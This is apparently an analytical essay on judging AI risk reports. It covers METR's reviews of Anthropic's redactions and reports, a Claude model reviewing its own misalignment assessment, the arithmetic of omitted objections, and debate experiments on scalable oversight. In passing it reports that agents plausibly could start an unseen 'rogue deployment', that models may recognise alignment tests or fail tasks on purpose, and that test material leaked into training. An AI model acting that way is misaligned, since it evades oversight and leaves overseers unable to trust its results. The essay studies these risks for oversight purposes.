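When METR assesses redactions, it asks what kind of information the developer removed and how much, whether the developer's stated reasons are accurate, and whether the removal fairly balances the company's interests against the public's. It also asks whether the missing text would affect any of METR's disagreements with the report. This last question matters most to readers, because they can't answer it themselves.

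In the pilot, METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR's judgement partly depended on some redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that information. The final report included some details, so the public knew roughly what kind of evidence was missing and why it mattered.

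METR accepted all five redactions in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 but corrected the stated reasons for two of them. Anthropic had attributed one to intellectual property, although the passage was only commercially sensitive. It had attributed the other to public safety, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR also thought that Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage. These corrections are small, but they show that METR had read the passages and compared them with the stated reasons.

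A redaction check covers only what is in the draft, so a developer could pass it by leaving sensitive evidence out. METR notes that it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it shared in private correspondence. The section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to check, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the employee survey, which readers saw only in summary.

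### Claude's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an external review of the August 2026 report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time. Outsiders reviewed the sections on automated research and misalignment anyway.

The report also came with Claude Mythos 5's review of the misalignment section. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

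The review objected to a fully redacted incident and to a reassuring passage about keeping certain data out of training. It also reported that some test material had leaked into the training data. Such a leak is a serious problem for a safety argument, because a model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere. In another part of the report, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to remove one set of transcripts had not worked for several generations of models.

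The model's comments also showed that senior staff at Anthropic had disagreed about the overall rating, with the decision to raise the risk level described as "genuinely contested". Readers can't see this disagreement from a rating of "low" alone, and knowing about it might reasonably make them less sure of the rating.

Anthropic accepted the main criticisms but published the draft without acting on them. It would have been better to fix the reassuring passage and publish the criticism as well. But readers of the August report could compare the passage with the objection to it. Readers of the 2025 pilot could not do this for the issues that disappeared during drafting.

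The specific criticisms deserve more weight than the model's favourable general verdict, because anyone with access to the records can check whether test material leaked into the training data. A 24-minute review is short enough to run on every draft and could catch factual mistakes before the human reviewer starts, but it is a poor substitute for the human review.

### When outsiders write the whole report

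METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 itself, whereas outside reviewers usually comment on a company's text. The report covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

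METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without anyone knowing. A company writing about its own models might have reached the same conclusion but would have had more reason to soften it.

Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, explains that METR first wrote a private report for each of four companies, and that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published report. A company could use this power to remove the facts behind an unwelcome finding. To guard against that, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers learn more from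 this statement than from a long list of redactions that doesn't explain what they affect.

Because METR wrote the assessment, it could investigate a danger that a company's own report might have ignored. But the assessment covered one month and one kind of danger, so it can't replace the companies' own reports.

It also says little about how Google, Meta and OpenAI treat objections to documents they write themselves. In other examples, OpenAI completed a similar assurance checklist when METR evaluated GPT-5, and outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro while having little contact with the company. Neither is quite the same as publishing a company's risk report alongside an outsider's list of disagreements with it.

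### What a reviewer's agreement proves

A reviewer can notice a problem only if the material she sees contains some sign of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the power-company developer's risk estimate is badly wrong. If the estimate is sound, the reviewer agrees with it 90% of the time. If it is badly wrong and she has the decisive evidence, she notices the error 80% of the time. Whenever she misses the error, she agrees with the estimate.

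Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a bad error. If the developer has shown a reviewer nearly everything, so that there is a 90% chance she has the decisive evidence, her agreement lowers the chance of a bad error to about 3%. If there is only a 25% chance that she has that evidence, her agreement lowers it only to 9%. Readers can't tell which case applies unless they know how much she saw, so a reviewer should describe her access in detail, including what she asked for and didn't get.

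METR is fairly open about these limits. In the pilot, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. In the review of automated research, its own tests and months of public use mattered more than the material Anthropic provided. Anthropic had no control over that evidence, so METR's agreement is more informative to readers. It would be less informative for a new model that only employees use, where almost all the evidence comes from the developer.

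The reviews changed the text of the reports, and Anthropic says the pilot also led it to revise its threat models and some of its training. Nothing in METR's reviews of the pilot report and the two February documents suggests that they changed any of the overall ratings. This may be because those ratings were about right, and METR did agree with all of them. But the biological-weapons rating, which METR had not reviewed, went up after Anthropic discovered the missing filters.

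Some objections also recur. METR warned in 2025 that the model might recognise alignment tests, and made this part of a major objection in March 2026. Mowshowitz raised the same problem in August. In March, METR also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. In August, Anthropic was still reporting gaps in its monitoring, even on some of its most sensitive systems. A developer should therefore start each new report with the unresolved objections to the last one and explain what it has done about them.

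### Publishing the disagreements

Authors should be able to correct mistakes before publication, as long as readers can see what the mistakes were. The simplest way is to publish the reviewer's first list of objections along with the final one, and explain how each objection was resolved. Here is an invented log for the power-company developer:

| Reviewer's objection | Severity at first | What the developer did | Result |
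|---|---|---|---|
| The practice tasks cover only one make of control system | Significant | Tested the model on two more makes, and it failed on both | Resolved by new evidence |
| The report claims that the model "cannot" carry out the attack | Significant | Changed "cannot" to "is very unlikely to" | Resolved by rewording |
| The monitoring team may be too small | Minor | Showed the reviewer staffing figures that it will not publish | Resolved by private information |
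| The redacted way around the filters adds more risk than the developer thinks | Critical | Kept its estimate of 1.9%, while the reviewer stayed at 2.5% | Unresolved |

Only the first change gives readers new evidence about the model. The second makes the report more accurate but doesn't make anyone safer. The third requires readers to trust the reviewer, and the fourth leaves them to decide whose argument is better. If the developer published only the final review, readers wouldn't see the first three objections.

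Developers also need to disclose corrections they make after publication. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview opens with a list of changes Anthropic made three days after releasing it. In one, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Anyone who had relied on the first version could see from the list that it had overstated the testing.

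The veto is harder to deal with. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either of its 2026 reviews of the February documents. It didn't, and its checks led METR only to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's control over future reviews to redactions, which would be better because even an unused veto may make a reviewer more cautious.

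The reviewer's verdict should appear in the summary next to the developer's rating and cover both the conclusion and the evidence. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" accurately describes the May review, but it leaves out METR's view that the report failed to show this. The verdict should also use the terms of the developer's rating scale. METR described the risk as "low" in the summary of its pilot review and "very low" in the main text, and Anthropic has since treated the difference between those ratings as important enough to correct in public.

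For the power-company model, the summary might read:

> We put the risk of a successful attack in the next six months at 1.9%, and our limit is 2%. One of our two outside reviewers puts the risk at 2.5%. They reviewed our tests and our filters, but not our plans for responding to an attack.

The developer would then have to explain why it was releasing a model that one of its reviewers considered too dangerous under its own rules.

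## How to weigh a one-sided document

Most safety cases and risk reports come without a log of reviewers' objections, so readers have to work out for themselves what is missing and how much it matters. A reader can do this in five steps:

1. Before opening the document, write down the objections to expect, with a rough chance that each one is serious.
2. While reading, mark each objection as answered, mentioned or absent.
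3. For each absent objection, ask whether the author could have known about it.
4. Look for an opposing source, especially on the absent objections.
5. Adjust the estimate of the risk.

The list of objections has to come before the reading because people who have read only one side tend to feel fully informed. A reader who doesn't know the field can take objections from a rival company's report on a similar model, or from outside reviews of the developer's last report. Five or six objections are enough to start with. ("How to find the strongest objections" explains how to search more thoroughly.)

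Nobody appears to have tested these five steps together. The best evidence for the early steps comes from Enke's experiment, where people neglected hidden numbers less after a one-line reminder to think about them.

Here is how a reader might fill in her list for the power-company safety case:

| Expected objection | In the safety case | Could the author have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding could let the model pass the practice tasks | Absent | Yes, developers often test models with scaffolding |
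| The practice tasks might be harder than the real attack | Answered: experts explain how they made the tasks easier | Yes |
| The model might fail the tasks on purpose | Mentioned: "we cannot fully rule this out" | Yes |
| One make of control system has a flaw that makes it easy to attack | Absent | No, the manufacturer discovered the flaw a week later |

The author mentions deliberate failure without saying how much risk it adds, so the reader can tell that the author is aware of the problem but has to estimate the risk herself. The new flaw is no reason to distrust the author, but it may add more risk than anything else on the list, so the reader should judge the author and the danger separately.

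An author who could have known about a problem may still not have known, as with Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a serious objection to a document exists. If one does, a candid author would include it 90% of the time and a selective author 20%. The reader finds no serious objection in the document. For each kind of author, how likely should she now think it is that one exists?

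Imagine 100 documents by each kind of author. In each group, 40 have a serious objection and 60 do not:

| Author | Objection printed | Objection left out | No serious objection | Chance of an objection after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 36 | 4 | 60 | 4 out of 64, or about 6% |
| Selective | 8 | 32 | 60 | 32 out of 92, or about 35% |
| Never looked | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 out of 100, or 40% |

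A document that reports no bad news is very reassuring if its author is known to publish bad news. It barely changes the reader's mind if the author is selective about what to report, and it gives her no information if the author never looked for problems.

The difference can decide whether a release looks acceptable. Suppose the power-company developer puts the risk at 1%, and the risk would be 8% if a serious objection existed. If a candid author mentions no such objection, the reader's estimate is about 1.4%, which is below the developer's limit of 2%. If a selective author writes the same document, the estimate is about 3.4%.

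Treating every omission as a sign of guilt is also a mistake. Even among the selective author's 92 silent documents, 60 had no serious objection to leave out. If the reader starts out thinking the author is equally likely to be candid or selective, one silent document raises the chance that the author is selective only from 50% to 59%. She would need several such documents, or a confirmed omission, before drawing a firm conclusion about the author.

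#### Objections that the author must have considered

The table assumes that authors have nothing to print when there is no serious objection. This is wrong for an obvious objection like scaffolding, because an author with a good answer would want to include it. Suppose the scaffolding objection has a 40% chance of being serious, and a selective author would discuss it 20% of the time if it were serious and 80% of the time if they could refute it. Out of 100 documents, 32 would omit a serious objection and 12 would omit a refutable one. When a document omits the objection, the chance that the objection is serious therefore rises to 32 out of 44, or about 73%.

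For each missing objection, the reader should ask whether the author would have mentioned it if they had a good answer. If so, its absence suggests that they didn't have one. If the objection is so remote that few authors would bother with it, its absence means very little.

#### Estimating how candid an author is

The 90% and 20% are invented, so a reader needs a basis for her own figures. She can take the serious problems that came to light after the author's earlier documents, pick out those the author knew about at the time, and count how many the documents mentioned. This method overstates the author's candor, because it leaves out problems that have not yet come to light. The count will also be small, so the estimate will be rough. The imprecision matters most for authors with a good reputation. If a candid author prints 80% of serious objections instead of 90%, the chance that a serious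 objection exists when none is printed nearly doubles, to about 12%.

Candour also doesn't help unless the author searches for problems. A candid author who looks in only half of the places where a problem could be will print about 45% of serious objections, so if the document mentions none, there is still a 27% chance that one exists. Anthropic showed some candour in its August report by publishing an AI model's criticism of the draft, but the missing filters showed that the company's search had been incomplete.

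### Hearing one advocate or two

The reader's fourth step is to look for an opposing source. AI researchers have tested whether this helps while studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less expert judge. Researchers usually measure what the opponent adds by comparing this kind of debate with a single advocate, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

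#### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. The advocates, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the stories and could quote short passages. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after hearing two advocates and 74% after hearing one.

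About half of judges' mistakes with a single advocate involved failing to get the key evidence from an advocate who was arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. Single advocates quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of opponents did, so a document can contain a lot of evidence and still leave out the evidence that matters.

When GPT-4 played the advocates, adding a second one made no clear difference. Judges were right 78% of the time with two and 80% with one. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence, repeated itself and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges were harder to fool even with one advocate.

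A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI advocates on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with two advocates, 78% with one and 60% with none. Judges who could question the two advocates did no better than judges who only read the debate.

Khan and colleagues also made their advocates more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most convincing. As the advocates improved, AI judges became more accurate when they heard two advocates but less accurate when they heard only one. If readers of risk reports respond the same way, they need critics most when a developer's report is especially well written.

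The judges had a tool that showed them which quotations really came from the story, an advantage that readers of risk reports often lack. Khan and colleagues warn that without the tool, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story. A critic who publishes test records is therefore more useful than one who describes tests that nobody else can see.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only AI judges, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with two advocates than with one on all nine sets. But when the advocates had no text to quote from that was hidden from the judges, judges did little or no better with two advocates than when they answered alone. When there was such a text, judges who were allowed to read it themselves did better than judges who only saw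 a debate about it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly explains the benefit in the story experiments by saying that the debate brings out evidence from the hidden text. A critic who has run her own tests, or read the developer's internal records, should therefore help readers more than one who only comments on the published report. Neither critic can replace the full evidence. Even when Cao and Sun's two advocates lead readers to the right answer on average, that answer is less precise than one based on everything the advocates know.

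One of Kenton and colleagues' variants more closely resembles a developer writing about its own model, because the single advocate chose which answer to defend. Judges believed the advocate equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but accepted its right answers a little less often.

#### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

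People usually have no opinion about an unfamiliar science-fiction story, but many readers of risk reports already have strong views about AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19. Sixty-eight Americans, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, judged the claims with help from one or two AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisers and fell slightly, from 61% to 60%, with one.

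The single adviser did the most harm by talking people out of correct answers. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only about half kept it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocates. The whole study had 507 participants. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but went from 51% to 49% after a single advocate. Because the debate group started lower, the nine-point gap between the final scores is a safer measure of debate's effect than that group's rise.

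When the final question was about a related point that the advocates hadn't debated, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been chance. Hearing both sides on scaffolding may therefore not correct a reader's view of the developer's other claims. Groups did better than individuals, with a weighted vote among several people reaching 65% after a debate.

These are the final accuracies of the human judges:

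| Experiment | Subject | Two advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Stories | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Stories | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 58% | 49% |

Except in the test with GPT-4, adding a second advocate raised accuracy by about ten percentage points each time. Even so, participants in the 2026 study were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss after reading both sides.

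### Where a second side helped less

In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants who already distrusted the mainstream view gained less from having an opposing adviser. They did only about five points better with two advisers than with one, which could be chance. Participants with mainstream views did 15 points better. The groups differed partly because the sceptics also improved with a single adviser, while the others got worse. These sceptics doubted medical experts, so the result is weak evidence that sceptics of AI companies have less need of an opposing source.

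Short exchanges may also be less useful. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came when the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Someone who reads a developer's report and then a critic's post has read one round, so she should check whether the developer has replied.

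A reader may get much of the benefit of a debate even if the two sides never answer each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people use advice from AI, describes earlier work that compared debate with several simpler methods. The best of these was to give the judge a separate one-sided argument for each answer.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much an opponent helps when a document is usually right. Their single advocate was wrong half of the time, which Kenton and colleagues admit makes it easy to beat. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow a rough correction. With a single adviser, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. With two advisers, they were right 70% of the time. If *q* is the chance that the single adviser is right, the two methods are equally good when:

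84*q* + 37(1 − *q*) = 70, so *q* ≈ 0.7

If a source is right more than about 70% of the time, people who behaved like these participants would be more accurate hearing only that source, because a critic can also talk readers out of a correct conclusion.

Readers should still listen to critics of a generally reliable developer. Readers rarely know how often a developer is right, and may need critics to find out. Being wrongly reassured about a catastrophe is also much worse than being wrongly alarmed. A reader can hear both sides and still give more weight to the one with the better record, which the participants could not do.

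### When an AI summarises the document

Many people will read a risk report through an AI-generated summary, and some summaries will be based on other summaries. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested an extreme version of this. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a text to another copy of the model, which did the same, and so on for 100 steps. People then read either the original or a final version that the model had prepared for human readers.

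One of the originals was a very cautious text about artificial sweeteners and weight. Readers rated its credibility at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.4 for the version that had been through the chain. They also thought the later version's level of confidence was more appropriate, although the chain had added no evidence.

This may be partly because the originals were oddly worded. The cautious one was full of words like "speculative" and "tentative", while an overconfident one called its claims a "mathematical fact". The model moved both towards moderate confidence, and readers then found both more credible. A carefully worded risk report might gain less credibility this way. But if a developer has good reason to be very unsure, a moderately confident summary will mislead readers about how unsure the developer is.

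Counterarguments were often lost along the chain. A text about data privacy began with three perspectives, and on average fewer than one remained at the end. All the originals acknowledged that every option had drawbacks, but only 59% of the final versions did. When a text contained several competing arguments, those rated less persuasive lost more of their content, even though they were valid. An objection that takes some explaining, such as the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested, could easily be lost too.

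Readers did rate the final versions as less balanced, and in a test with a news article they found the final version less informative. But noticing the problem didn't let them fill in the missing facts. They answered 42% of factual questions about the article correctly, compared with over 80% for people who had read the original.

Nobody passes a risk report through 100 AI models, and other models or instructions might preserve more. But most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the hedged wording in the news article typically disappeared after one step. The article contained only two hedges, so this is weak evidence about what any single summary would lose.

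A reader who needs a summary can ask an AI for the document's strongest objections, the author's answer to each and the page numbers, and then check those pages. She should also compare the summary's wording of the main conclusion with the original, since a summary can shorten "very unlikely, if our tests are accurate" to "very unlikely".

### When an AI judges the argument

The experiments give some reason for caution about asking an AI model whether a developer's argument is convincing, especially if the model sees only the developer's side. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 76% of the time with two advocates but only 54% with one, which is close to guessing. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 19 points more accurate with two advisers than with one. With two, both it and GPT-4o were about as accurate as the human participants.

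More capable judges don't always benefit from hearing an opponent. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. Both models were usually right before they read any arguments, so they had more correct answers that a debate could overturn than the human judges did. A reader can guard against this by asking the model how serious each objection on her list is before giving it the document. If its answer changes afterwards, she can ask which piece of evidence changed it and check that evidence herself.

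Asking several copies of the same model differs from asking several reviewers. When Carro and colleagues let groups of similar AI judges discuss their answers, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one. The reverse was true in more varied groups, but none of the group methods significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy.

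A weaker model may judge better from a record of how two sides settled their differences than from a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a format in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. The collaborative format improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse with it. A reader with a basic AI tool might give it the log of how a developer and its reviewer resolved each objection, if they have published one. A reader with a stronger model could instead give it the developer's report and the reviewer's original criticism.

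The researchers could score the judges because all of these tests had a known right answer. Even experts often disagree about whether a safety case justifies its conclusion, so a model's accuracy on stories or COVID-19 claims is only a rough guide to how well it would judge a safety case.
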